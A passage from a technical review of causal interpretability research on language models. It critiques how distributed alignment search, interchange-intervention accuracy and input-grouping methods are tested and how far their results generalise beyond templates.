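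Some of this correlation follows automatically from how the study measured the strength of a model's prediction of a gap. The measure compares the model's predictions after "what" with those after "that", and it equals the log odds-ratio of a swap that turns one run completely into the other. Any direction that carries a fixed share of the difference between the two runs would therefore produce a perfect correlation. The result is still compatible with a shared mechanism. If the model only weakly predicts a gap after "hates art and loves", a swap has little difference to transfer, so a small effect there is not evidence of a different mechanism.

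### Seven languages

The same approach works across languages. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) tests a direction learned in one language on 100 held-out sentence pairs in another. The study covers filler–gap constructions, subject–verb agreement and the gender of pronouns, using four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. It includes 15 languages, but the filler–gap experiments cover only seven: English, German, Dutch, French, Italian, Russian and Bulgarian.

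In every model, directions transferred significantly better between languages than to either control task. One control task was translating "dog" and "give", and the other was a different grammatical task. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. In the one model whose training data are public, the amount of training text in a language was only weakly related to how well its filler–gap direction transferred.

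The filler–gap templates are all versions of "I know what she saw", so a direction might only match words with their translations. To check this, the researchers changed the expected next words, for example from "the" and a full stop to "a" and a comma. The agreement directions still beat the nonsense control in every comparison when "has" and "have" replaced "is" and "are". The filler–gap directions did so in only four of the 12 combinations of model and token position, and three of those four were at the verb.

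Boguraev and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the smaller number of languages and the way they scaled the scores. All the differences had the expected sign. But their conclusion that the directions are not just overfitted to particular words is much better supported for agreement than for filler–gap dependencies.

### New words in the same construction

It is harder for a direction to work on several constructions than on a single template. But each construction is still a template, and nearly every sentence in the seven English examples above contains "the man liked". A direction can therefore transfer between constructions without being tested on new vocabulary.

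Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, filled the same seven constructions with different vocabulary, drawn from a list of 4,275 words, and again learned directions with one construction left out. They used two test sets, one with the same vocabulary and templates as the training data and one with entirely different words and a second template for each construction. In Pythia 1B, the DAS directions did not generalise to the second set. Full-vector patching gave a consistent pattern on both.

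Kumon and Yanaka conclude that DAS overfitted, and say that earlier studies of grammar didn't check for this enough. Overfitting was likely because a direction in this model has 2,048 numbers and each construction supplied only 200 sentence pairs for training. Directions learned inside single attention heads generalized better. The experiment changed the words and the template together, so it can't show which change caused the failure.

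The comparison with full-vector patching is also not entirely fair, because patching has no trained parameters to overfit and, as with the belief stories, can succeed on both sets even if the model stores the variable along different directions in each. Either DAS missed a direction that all the sentences share, or no such direction exists. Training on a much wider range of words and templates might show which is true.

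Kumon and Yanaka also used patching to study words like "any", which need a suitable context such as a negation or a question. They found no common mechanism across eight constructions that allow "any", so patching does not automatically produce the agreement found among the filler–gap constructions.

### Sentences from a corpus

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald wanted to extend their work to natural sentences but found it difficult, because each sentence must be paired with a matched one. Kumon and Yanaka tested natural sentences on a small scale, repeating their patching in Pythia 1B on 20 sentences with embedded questions from the English Web Treebank, a corpus of web text. The three attention heads that mattered most on the templates, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9, also scored highly on the corpus sentences.

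This is direct evidence that a finding from templates can hold on text not written for the experiment, but it covers only 20 sentences, one fairly common construction and one model, and it concerns the heads, not a learned direction. None of these filler–gap studies swapped along a frozen DAS direction in a corpus sentence.

The three heads may not be specific to filler–gap dependencies either. When Kumon and Yanaka amplified them, Pythia got better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences on a standard benchmark, including for other phenomena such as agreement between a verb and a distant subject. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads track sentence structure more generally. Olah's arithmetic components raised the same question of specificity.

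Boguraev and Mahowald used far more natural text, but only to interpret a direction. They learned a second direction in GPT-2 that separates acceptable sentences with "and" from odd ones, then measured where 100,000 eight-token fragments of Project Gutenberg books fall along it. Fragments near the acceptable end often link two actions, as in "look up and see", while those near the other end join nouns, as in "books and papers". Boguraev and Mahowald describe this analysis as qualitative and noisy. It involved no swaps, so it can't show whether GPT-2 uses the direction when it processes text from those books.

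Agreement is easier to study in natural text, because changing "key" to "keys" usually leaves a grammatical sentence and changes which verb form is correct. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) searched Pythia 1B for the components behind agreement, using a template like "The key to the cabinet is". They narrowed the main pathway down to 18 neurons and one attention head. They report that this circuit also works on other templates, including ones with relative clauses, and on sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The circuit is a fixed set of components rather than a subspace found by DAS, but they also found that its signal passes through a single direction in the attention head.

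## Predicting errors on altered prompts

On the digit-labelled questions, Gemma's subspace still encoded the position of the right option, even where it no longer controlled the answer. Such a subspace might help spot mistakes. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang and colleagues learned alignments on clean prompts, froze them, and used them to predict which of a model's answers to altered prompts were wrong.

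They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks. Three were familiar: the Mary-and-John sentences, price comparison, and naming the country a city is in, using data from RAVEL. The fourth was MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In the fifth, the system prompt tells the model to pretend it knows nothing about the Harry Potter books, and the user asks which book a passage comes from. This imitates *unlearning*, the removal of knowledge from a model, although here the knowledge stays in the weights. An answer counts as correct if it doesn't reveal which book it is.

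### Ten alterations

The researchers altered each task in two ways, looking for changes that lower accuracy but leave the rule for the right answer the same.

| Task | Alteration | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price comparison | Lira signs instead of dollar signs | 96% | 91% |
| Price comparison | Typos and stray symbols | 96% | 80% |
| Names | Names of ancient Chinese poets, in Chinese | 98% | 83% |
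| Names | Reworded as a story with a question | 98% | 71% |
| City's country | "City" and "country" written as 市 and 国 | 90% | 86% |
| City's country | Both worked examples from Suriname | 90% | 72% |
| MMLU | Options labelled Alfa, Bravo, Charlie, Delta | 65% | 60% |
| MMLU | A fifth option, "The correct answer is A" | 65% | 55% |
| Harry Potter | Passages of 128 words instead of 10 to 64 | 97% | 96% |
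| Harry Potter | Reworded request | 97% | 92% |

The paper's main table lists 78% accuracy for the worked examples, but the scores beside that figure match the Suriname version in the appendix, where accuracy was 72%.

Some of these changes go further than those in the Alpaca study. The reworded names task, for example, paraphrases the question itself, so the model has to say which of two characters in a story probably receives the object in the end.

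### Counterfactual simulation

The main method, *counterfactual simulation*, starts from clean prompts that the model answers correctly. The researchers used DAS to find the subspace for each task's variable, training it on 10,000 pairs of such prompts. They then tested a new prompt as follows:

1. Run the model on the new prompt, and record its answer and its activations in the subspace.
2. Work out which value of the variable would explain that answer.
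3. Insert the recorded activations into k clean prompts, one at a time.
4. Count how often the clean prompt's answer changes as the high-level model predicts for that value.

In symbols, with v for the value from the second step:

score = (1/k) · Σᵢ 1[ output on clean prompt i after the swap = high-level model's output on prompt i with the variable set to v ]

A high score predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is right.

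Suppose the new prompt says that Ouyang Xiu and Li Qingzhao were working at the store, and that Li Qingzhao decided to give a drink to someone. The model answers "Ouyang Xiu", which implies that it identified the second name as the repeated one. The clean prompt names Mary first and John second, and Mary gives the drink, so its answer is "John". If the inserted activations encode that the second name repeats, the clean prompt's answer should change to "Mary".

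Price comparison has two variables, one for each limit check. If the model answers "Yes", the amount should have passed both checks. The researchers insert the result of each check into a clean prompt that fails only that check, and each swap should change the answer from "No" to "Yes". A "No" is harder to test because either check could have failed. The researchers also noticed that Llama may skip the upper-limit check once the lower-limit check has failed, a shortcut that the original algorithm doesn't include.

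The method can be trained without examples of wrong answers, which helps when errors are rare. But it requires k extra runs for every prompt.

### Value probing

*Value probing* avoids those extra runs. The researchers train a linear classifier on the subspace, using clean prompts, to tell which value the variable has. For a new prompt, the score is the probability of the classifier's most likely value:

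score = maxᵢ P(variable = vᵢ | activations in the subspace)

For the names task, the classifier might give "second name repeats" a probability of 98% on one prompt and 55% on another, which would make the answer to the latter prompt more doubtful. The probability can be low because the activations fall between two values or because they are far from the classifier's training data.

### Results on the altered prompts

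The researchers compared these methods with two older approaches. One uses the model's *confidence*, the probability it gave to its own output. The other trains a probe on labelled right and wrong answers to clean prompts, usually using the activations at the prompt's last token.

The measure is AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table covers seven of the ten alterations and shows only the best of four versions of the confidence score.

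| Alteration | Confidence | Probe, last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lira signs | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| 市 and 国 | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| "The correct answer is A" | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Reworded Harry Potter request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

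Counterfactual simulation was also the best method for prices with typos and for the reworded names task, so it was best in eight out of ten cases. It brought no gain on the relabelled MMLU options and was clearly worse than confidence on the longer Harry Potter passages. On the reworded Harry Potter request, its lead over confidence was smaller than the variation between runs.

The older methods did well on clean prompts, where the last-token probe averaged 0.88 over the five tasks, close to the 0.90 for counterfactual simulation. On the altered prompts, the probe fell to 0.71, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.86.

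The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. This is the difference in AUC-ROC points between counterfactual simulation (0.862) and the best single version of the confidence score (0.723). Counterfactual simulation leads the best older method for each alteration by about 6 points. That comparison is harsh on counterfactual simulation, since picking the best older method for each alteration would require labelled answers to the altered prompts.

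The lead also depends on the method and how it is applied. With lira signs, counterfactual simulation scored 0.856 when the researchers extracted "yes" or "no" from the model's output, but only 0.624, no better than confidence, when they used the probabilities of the output's first tokens. Value probing averaged about 0.75 over the ten alterations, only slightly above confidence. An ordinary probe averaged 0.78 when the researchers placed it at the variable's site instead of the last token, so a good part of the gain comes from knowing that site.

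The advantage of counterfactual simulation is clearest in the series that includes the Suriname prompts. Each prompt gives two cities from the same country as worked examples, then asks about a city in another country. With examples from Vietnam, accuracy was 89% and one version of the confidence score reached 0.93. With examples from Suriname, that version fell to 0.74. Counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.92 and 0.95 across the series.

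### Altered sources and clean bases

According to the paper's poster, the method is based on the idea that if the model implements the same causal mechanism on an unfamiliar example, it probably answers that example correctly. The results are good evidence that the frozen subspace still carries information about success and failure on altered prompts, but much weaker evidence that the model runs the same algorithm on them.

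One reason is that the altered prompt is always the source of the swap and never the base. A successful swap shows that the altered prompt put a value into the subspace and that the model's later layers can use this value on a clean prompt, but not that they used it on the altered prompt. For Gemma, digit labels did little harm when they were in the source prompt but made about half the swaps fail when they were in the base prompt.

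The method relies on the value in the subspace sometimes differing from the model's answer. Suppose a prompt mentions two cities in Suriname, and the model then wrongly gives "Suriname" as the country of Lima. The subspace at "Lima" may still hold "Peru", meaning that the model computed the variable but didn't use it in its answer. Inserting that value into a clean prompt then produces "Peru", which doesn't match the model's answer, so the low score correctly predicts an error.

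The opposite error is harder to catch. If the subspace holds "Suriname", the model will also answer "Suriname" on the clean prompt, and the wrong answer gets a high score. For the names task, Huang and colleagues allow the expected value to be taken from the prompt instead of the model's answer. This would catch a wrong value in the subspace but miss errors that arise later. It also requires knowing which name repeats, which is already enough to determine the right answer.

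A high AUC-ROC doesn't imply a high IIA, because AUC-ROC measures only whether correctly answered prompts score higher than wrongly answered ones. If swaps from every correctly answered prompt succeeded 30% of the time, and swaps from every wrongly answered one 20% of the time, AUC-ROC would be a perfect 1 even though most swaps failed. Anyone using the method would also have to choose a cut-off score, and one that works on clean prompts might not work on altered ones.

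A swap can also produce the predicted answer without acting through the proposed mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) studies this in models with extra pathways planted in them to make it possible. Measuring how far the swapped activations lie from ordinary ones did not reliably identify these cases. Tests that followed the effect downstream and then removed it identified them more reliably.

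A feature of a network can predict its behavior without causing it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied 270 small transformers trained to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data equally well. One accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets, and the other also requires proper nesting, so only the first accepts "())(". Some networks had attention heads that tracked where the nesting broke. The presence of these heads, observed only on strings like the training data, predicted that a network would apply the nesting rule to new strings. But when the researchers disabled the attention patterns in networks with one common type of these heads, the networks followed the nesting rule *more* often.

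Li and colleagues predicted differences between networks, whereas Huang and colleagues predicted which of one network's answers are wrong. Li and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' finding that causal features predicted errors best. But it means we can't conclude that a network uses a feature on new inputs just because the feature predicts its behaviour there.

### Partly known mechanisms

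The largest gains came on the price and name tasks, for which earlier studies had worked out most of the algorithm. The high-level models for the other tasks are much less detailed.

For MMLU, the only intermediate variable is the position of the chosen option, which the researchers looked for at the last token in layer 17. As with the school-science questions, the high-level model leaves out how Llama gets from the question to that position, although Llama presumably makes most of its mistakes in that step. A confident wrong choice would put a clear position into the subspace, as Gemma's wrong choices usually did, and so pass the test. So it is unsurprising that counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than confidence on clean MMLU prompts (0.785 against 0.810).

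In the Harry Potter task, the variable is whether the books come up, and it determines whether the model refuses. This again leaves out how the model recognises a passage from the novels. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they know only part of the mechanism for these tasks, but argue that even this part improves prediction. The results support that claim for the distracting option, where the gain was 4 points, but hardly for the other three alterations of these two tasks.

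One advantage of these tasks over the others is that nobody wrote the exam questions and passages for the experiment. But the alignments were also fitted on such text, so the tests don't show whether a subspace fitted on templates also works on prose.

### A test on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried both methods on a new problem. Two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged whether each was correct with a single "Yes" or "No". The variable is this verdict, and the aim is to predict when it is wrong. They learned a six-dimensional subspace for the verdict on programs in one programming language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on programs in another. The table gives the average AUC-ROC.

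| Method | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

This is a partial replication for Qwen. Value probing beat the best older method for each pair of languages by about 0.04 on average, a significant difference. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead. The advantage for Qwen came mainly from identifying problems on which Qwen's verdicts are unreliable. On comparisons between programs for the same problem, all the trained methods scored about 0.62.

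Errors were harder to predict across benchmarks. With subspaces learned on algorithmic puzzles and tested on practical tasks that call software libraries, both causal methods scored below 0.5 for Qwen, which is worse than guessing. When the subspaces were learned on the practical tasks and tested on the puzzles, the methods scored 0.68 and 0.70, about the same as using confidence.

Campos and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered. For Qwen on new languages, random subspaces of the same size scored only 0.48 to 0.61, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the learned ones, so DAS had found something useful. But reading the subspace worked as well as swapping it and took a fraction of the compute.

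In gpt-oss, a high IIA did not indicate which subspaces helped predict errors. In layers 17 to 21, swaps changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, yet value probing there scored 0.52 to 0.58 on new languages, no better than with random subspaces. In two earlier layers, where IIA was only 0.54 to 0.64, value probing scored 0.56 to 0.68. Huang and colleagues found that AUC-ROC generally rises with IIA on clean prompts, except in some early layers where swaps worked well but predictions were poor. They suggest that a model may compute such a variable easily whether or not it answers correctly. The explanation for gpt-oss may be simpler, since a subspace that fully controls a "Yes" or "No" can encode the verdict without encoding any sign of doubt about it.

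## Finding the inputs on which an alignment holds

An average IIA of 70% could mean that a network follows the proposed algorithm on most inputs, or that the algorithm is wrong everywhere and often predicts the right output by coincidence. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that the average can't distinguish these two cases.

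Researchers can therefore answer the criticism of templates by reporting which inputs an explanation works on. The 2021 entailment study did this with its cliques, which allowed no failed swaps, but it gave no rule for assigning new examples to a clique. Two newer methods allow some failures, and one of them also learns a rule for assigning new examples.

### Joining inputs that swap successfully

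In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Puyin, Tan and colleagues start from an alignment with a middling IIA. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly and try the swap on every pair. As in the 2021 study, they join two inputs if the swaps in both directions give the predicted output. Requiring both is stricter than IIA. If each direction succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the other, only 81% of pairs qualify.

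They then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined. Finding the largest such group is too slow in general, so they use a greedy search. The search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most joins and keeps adding whichever input leaves the group most densely joined, as long as at least 98% of the pairs remain joined. They set aside the largest group found and can repeat the search on the rest. The inputs left at the end form the last group.

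The last step is to train a classifier to predict an input's group from either a simple description of the input or features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from the network's activations. If the classifier is also accurate on inputs that weren't used to form the groups, the groups follow some pattern rather than arising by chance.

### A site that holds part of the answer

Puyin and colleagues first tried this on a GPT-2 small model that they had trained on a logic task. Each input ends in six tokens, t₀ to t₅, and the answer is

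o₅ = (o₁ and o₂) or o₃

where o₁ means that t₂ and t₄ differ, o₂ that t₀ and t₅ differ, and o₃ that t₁ and t₃ match. Each of the three is true about half the time.

They deliberately began with a crude high-level model whose only variable was the final answer, o₅. DAS found it almost perfectly at the end of the prompt, as one would expect. It also found a direction at an earlier token, in layer 7, with an IIA of 0.78. That direction turned out to track only o₃, which this pair of inputs can reveal:

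| | o₁ and o₂ | o₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | False | True | True |
| Source | True | False | True |
| Base after the swap, if the site holds o₅ | | | True |
| Base after the swap, if the site holds only o₃ | False | False | False |

A site that holds only o₃ gives the wrong output when the source's o₃ is false and "o₁ and o₂" differs between base and source. This happens in ½ × (2 × ¼ × ¾) = 3/16 of swaps, so such a site should score about 0.81, close to the 0.78 that DAS reached. A site with no influence would score 0.53.

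The grouping suggested o₃ as a variable, although nobody had proposed it. In the main group, "o₁ and o₂" was almost always false, and when it is false, the answer equals o₃. Success in this group is informative because the source's o₃ differs from the base's in about half the pairs.

The remaining inputs, where "o₁ and o₂" is true, also had a high IIA among themselves. But the answer to all of them is True, so swaps between them should not change it, and even a site with no influence would score 100%. The low IIA *between* the two groups is informative because it shows that the site lacks "o₁ and o₂".

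A high score within a group is therefore only weak evidence that the site holds the variable under test. In the main group, "this site holds o₅" and "this site holds o₃" predict the same output for every pair, because the grouping has removed the inputs on which they differ. Puyin and colleagues use the group to look for a better algorithm, which seems right. They added "o₁ and o₂" as a variable, found a site that held it almost perfectly, and repeated the grouping at an earlier site where the fit was weaker. The new main group contained only inputs with o₁ false.

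Success in that group is also automatic, because "o₁ and o₂" is always false there. A direct search with DAS provides better evidence, since it found o₃ and o₁ at the two sites where the groups had suggested they would be. Puyin and colleagues conclude that the network computes the formula as written, rather than the equivalent (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃).

### The ends of a list

The second experiment again tests retrieval from lists. Each prompt contains ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and asks who filled one of the containers. Puyin and colleagues tested the purely positional account by full-vector patching in layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. Gur-Arieh and colleagues later combined the positional mechanism with two others.

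Among 512 prompts, 24% of the pairs were joined. If pairs were joined at random at that rate, the largest fully joined group would have about eight prompts. The search instead separated questions about the first three statements and the last one from questions about the middle six. If the questions were spread evenly across positions, those first three and the last would account for about 200 prompts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found the same split by checking each position in turn.

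Two classifiers then sorted new prompts of the same kind. The table shows results for the prompts each classifier assigned to the well-explained group.

| What the classifier used | IIA | Pairs joined |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the statement in question | 90% | 81% |
| Internal features | 98% | 97% |

The position-based selection does not guarantee success. With four equally common positions, the base and source questions are about different positions in three quarters of the pairs, so a site with no influence would score about 25%.

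Puyin and colleagues take the higher score for internal features as a sign that Gemma itself represents the difference between the two groups. They may be right, but a classifier can also raise IIA by accepting fewer prompts, or prompts about fewer positions. For example, accepting only questions about the first statement would guarantee success. The 98% is therefore most useful when reported with the number of prompts accepted and their mix of positions.

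### English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities

For the third experiment, Puyin and colleagues used multi-task DAS with prompts from RAVEL to find a subspace for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B. IIA on held-out data was 14.3%, lower than both of the method's cause scores for language in Llama2-7B.

About 10% of the pairs were joined. One group was almost entirely English-speaking cities and another almost entirely Spanish-speaking cities, and both had an IIA of about 98%. The other cities formed a group with a very low IIA, and swaps between languages generally failed. Puyin and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but has lost the finer information needed to change one language into another.

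The 98% is much less impressive than it looks, because a swap that did nothing would score 100% on an all-English group. If the base is "People in San Francisco speak" and the source is the same sentence about London, the answer should still be "English" after the language is swapped. The same is true of every other pair in the group, and the researchers had kept only prompts that Llama already answers correctly.

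A subspace with no influence would also produce the rest of the pattern. It would join only cities that share a language, so the largest groups would correspond to the most common languages. If a quarter of the cities were English-speaking and a fifth Spanish-speaking, pairs within those two languages alone would make up 0.25² + 0.20², or about 10%, of all pairs. Multi-task DAS can produce subspaces with almost no influence, as Huang and colleagues found for the past tense of new verbs.

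Llama's answers on the failed swaps could settle the matter. If Llama still answers "French" when Paris is the base and Madrid is the source, the subspace has little influence on the language. If it answers neither "French" nor "Spanish", the swap has disrupted something, and the conclusion about lost information becomes more plausible. The separation of the English and Spanish groups is already evidence against a usable distinction between those two languages in the subspace, because with one, swaps between the groups would succeed and the groups would merge.

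The classifier doesn't support the result either. It predicted a city's group with 90% accuracy, but it used features of the full activations, not just of the subspace. Its accuracy shows only that the language people speak in a city can be predicted from Llama's activations, which was not in dispute.

Earlier work guarded against this problem with requirements that an all-English group fails. In their 2020 entailment study, Geiger and colleagues accepted a group only if it contained both values of the variable, and the 2021 search by Geiger and colleagues had a similar requirement.

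Mueller and colleagues use a different safeguard for RAVEL's cities in their benchmark. Half of their base prompts ask about the attribute being swapped, so a site can't score well just by leaving other attributes alone. This would not help within an all-English group, where a swap doesn't change the answer even when the question is about language. A simple remedy is to score only swaps that should change the answer, which would leave plenty of pairs for the position-based result on lists but none for the English group.

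### Different algorithms for different inputs

When one algorithm failed to explain some inputs, Pîslar and colleagues tried other algorithms on them rather than setting them aside. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. They then used DAS to look for seven variables in each layer: the three numbers (X, Y and Z), their three pairwise sums, and the total.

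Up to layer 4 of GPT-2, each of the three numbers could be found separately. By layer 11, only the total could be found. In the layers between, the partial sums and single numbers fitted the results of some swaps but not others. X + Y fitted better than the other two-number sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can combine X and Y before it gets to Z.

The total scored 100% in every layer, but an algorithm whose only variable is the total leaves out how the network computes it. Pîslar and colleagues call this algorithm the *trivial model*.

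A *combined model* divides the inputs among several algorithms. In an example that they use to explain the idea, the network adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is 4 to 6, and adds all three at once when X is larger. In the experiments, a greedy procedure chooses the division:

1. For each algorithm, give every pair of inputs a weight of 1 if the swap succeeds in both directions, 0.5 if it succeeds in one, and 0 if it fails in both.
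2. Rank the inputs by how well they swap with the others, and add them to a group while the average weight stays above a chosen IIA.
3. Assign the largest group to its algorithm, then repeat with the remaining inputs.
4. Assign whatever is left to the trivial model.

The *strength* of a combined model is the share of inputs that it assigns to algorithms other than the trivial one. Strength trades off against IIA. If the model assigns every input to the trivial algorithm, its IIA is guaranteed to be 100%, but its strength is zero. Assigning every input to a single informative algorithm instead raises strength to 100% but usually lowers IIA.

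For addition in layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than their component algorithms when the required IIA was between 90% and 100%, but not when it was 80%. Results were similar in layer 10 of a GPT-2 small model trained on logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", which have 64 possible forms. When the required IIA was 100%, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When it was 80%, every algorithm covered all inputs.

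The logic figures are open to the same objection as the English group. Suppose a site has no influence on the answer, and an algorithm's variable is X. Swapping X among the 32 inputs where X is true should never change the answer, so this site covers 50% of the inputs with an IIA of 100%. A second algorithm's variable is the value of X after applying any "not" directly in front of it. Of the other 32 inputs, 16 share the same value of this variable, which brings coverage to 75%, the figure reported for these two algorithms combined.

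The 80% threshold is also low. Over all 64 inputs, X differs between base and source in half the pairs and affects the answer in half of those, so a site with no influence scores about 75%. The 88% result is better evidence, because two groups of this automatic kind can't cover that much. Addition is an even better test, because fixing X leaves only 10% of the inputs.

The groups' scores also count only swaps within each group. If one algorithm covers half the inputs and another covers a quarter, only 0.5² + 0.25², or about 31%, of all pairs contribute to the reported IIA. Pîslar and colleagues used the same swaps to choose the groups and to score them. The procedure produces no general rule for which algorithm an input belongs to, so a new kind of input would have to be tested with swaps before anyone could assign it.

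### Choosing inputs after seeing the scores

Almost any hypothesis can reach a high score if researchers can discard the inputs on which it fails. This problem extends beyond these two methods. Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that interpretability researchers routinely adjust their test sets as results come in, which makes it easy to overstate how well an explanation fits.

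Readers also can't count on spotting this afterwards. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies a different kind of explanation, which tells people what change to an input would have changed a decision. It finds that selective reporting can look the same as ordinary variation, even under strong transparency, and recommends setting rules in advance.

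Asiaee's remedy is to declare which inputs and swaps a score is about before running the test. Researchers may still concentrate on suspected failures if they weight each result by

w = (probability of the swap in the declared test) / (probability with which the researcher sampled it)

Suppose 60% of the sources in the declared test have questions about the middle of a list, but a researcher who expects trouble there makes them 80% of the sample. The researcher then weights each result from those sources by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and each of the others by 0.4/0.2 = 2. If swaps using the middle-of-list sources succeed 20% of the time and the others always succeed, the raw average is 36%, but the weighted average is 52%, the correct value for the declared test.

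Weighting can't correct for inputs that the researcher never samples. A researcher who drops the middle of the list is making a claim about a narrower set of prompts, and has to describe that set.

The classifiers in *Bucketing the Good Apples* provide such a description. "Gemma retrieves names by position when the question is about the first three statements or the last" is a claim that anyone can test on new prompts, and it could have failed. An arbitrary collection of successes would not have led to a rule that worked on unseen prompts. This is a good answer to the objection that a hypothesis was rescued by selecting the inputs that fit it, but it doesn't address automatic success. A classifier could also recognise the English-speaking cities, even though the swaps among them provided no evidence for the alignment.

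The unseen prompts were also very similar to the ones used for grouping. In the list experiment, they had the same sentence frame and number of statements, and their names, containers and drinks came from the same 20-word lists. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying how networks change during training, warns that explanations tested only on the distribution that produced them can create an "illusion of understanding".

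The experiment leaves questions open even about longer lists. The tenth statement is last in a list of ten but in the middle of a list of 20, so a rule based on a statement's number would accept prompts it should reject. The classifier based on internal features might adapt, or it might have learned features peculiar to lists of ten. It also has to assign every input to one of its training groups, even a news report that resembles none of them.

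A stronger test would freeze the alignment and the classifier, apply them to longer lists or to prose, and measure IIA only on the inputs the classifier accepts. The classifier might accept very few, but if IIA stayed high on those, researchers would at least know when to rely on the alignment. They would need labelled pairs to run this test, but not to use the classifier afterwards.

Puyin and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a task and a candidate alignment to start from, and that they have tried it mainly on algorithms with a single variable. They expect that with several interacting variables, errors could accumulate and make large groups with a high IIA hard to find.

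## What a failed transfer implies

An alignment can pass every test on one set of inputs and fail on an input outside that set. More testing on the same set can't rule this out, because two systems that work differently can agree on every input in the set, even under swaps.

### A coincidence in the inputs

A puzzle from an online discussion of causal theories of interpretability shows this with a few binary variables. The system copies one input, x₁, to a middle variable, x₃, and then copies x₃ to the output. A second input, x₂, has no effect on the output. The proposed high-level model is a chain in which Y₁ sets Y₂, and Y₂ sets the output. The alignment correctly pairs Y₂ with x₃, but it pairs Y₁ with x₂, the input that has no effect.

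Suppose that (0, 0) and (1, 1) are the only inputs that ever occur.

| Test | System's output | High-level model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Input (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Input (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Input (0, 0), middle variable set to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input (1, 1), middle variable set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The alignment passes every test on the two permitted inputs, with an IIA of 100%, and fails as soon as x₁ and x₂ differ.

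The puzzle's author objects that the explanation is already wrong on the two permitted inputs, because it names x₂ as the cause of the output. The author doesn't think anyone should expect an abstraction to guarantee results on new inputs. A commenter replied that an explanation may hold only on narrow inputs, as long as it states the condition, here x₁ = x₂. The author answered that this condition makes the predictions correct but doesn't make the explanation good.

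Another commenter showed that the problem is general. For any system with an abstraction that holds on n inputs, one can number those inputs and build a second system that also reads the number, behaves like the first up to n, and adds 1 to every result after that. The abstraction holds for the second system on all n inputs but fails on the next one. The commenter concluded that causal models always need assumptions about their inputs. The author agreed, and wanted interpretability researchers to think harder about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable.

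The second system is contrived, but coincidences like x₁ = x₂ are common in templates. In the BigToM stories, for example, "the first possibility" and "the outdated belief" could be the same thing.

Networks can also learn the wrong feature when two features coincide. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on handwritten digits whose ink hue tracked the size of the digit. After 60,000 examples, the networks made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited individual digits, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels 26% of the time, the same rate at which hue-based labels disagreed with shape-based ones. They also proved that no learner can rule out such errors by collecting more data of the same kind.

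### Failing to fit

An alignment can fail to transfer only if it first worked on its original prompts. Dalton (2026), *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carried one in four-digit addition inside two versions of the open language model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. One version had stopped after supervised fine-tuning, and the other had completed all the later training.

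Dalton used Boundless DAS on pairs of problems that differed in whether a one was carried into the tens or hundreds column. After a swap, exactly one digit of the answer should change, so a site with no influence would score 0%.

| | Fine-tuning only | All training |
|---|---|---|
| IIA, 256 tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| IIA, 64 held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Other digits unchanged, held-out pairs | 62.5% | 90.3% |

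Dalton writes that neither intervention "transfers reliably" to the held-out problems, but the scores were close to zero on the tuning pairs too, and the fully trained version did slightly better on the held-out problems. The held-out problems were also of the same kind as the others, so they would have been a weak test of transfer.

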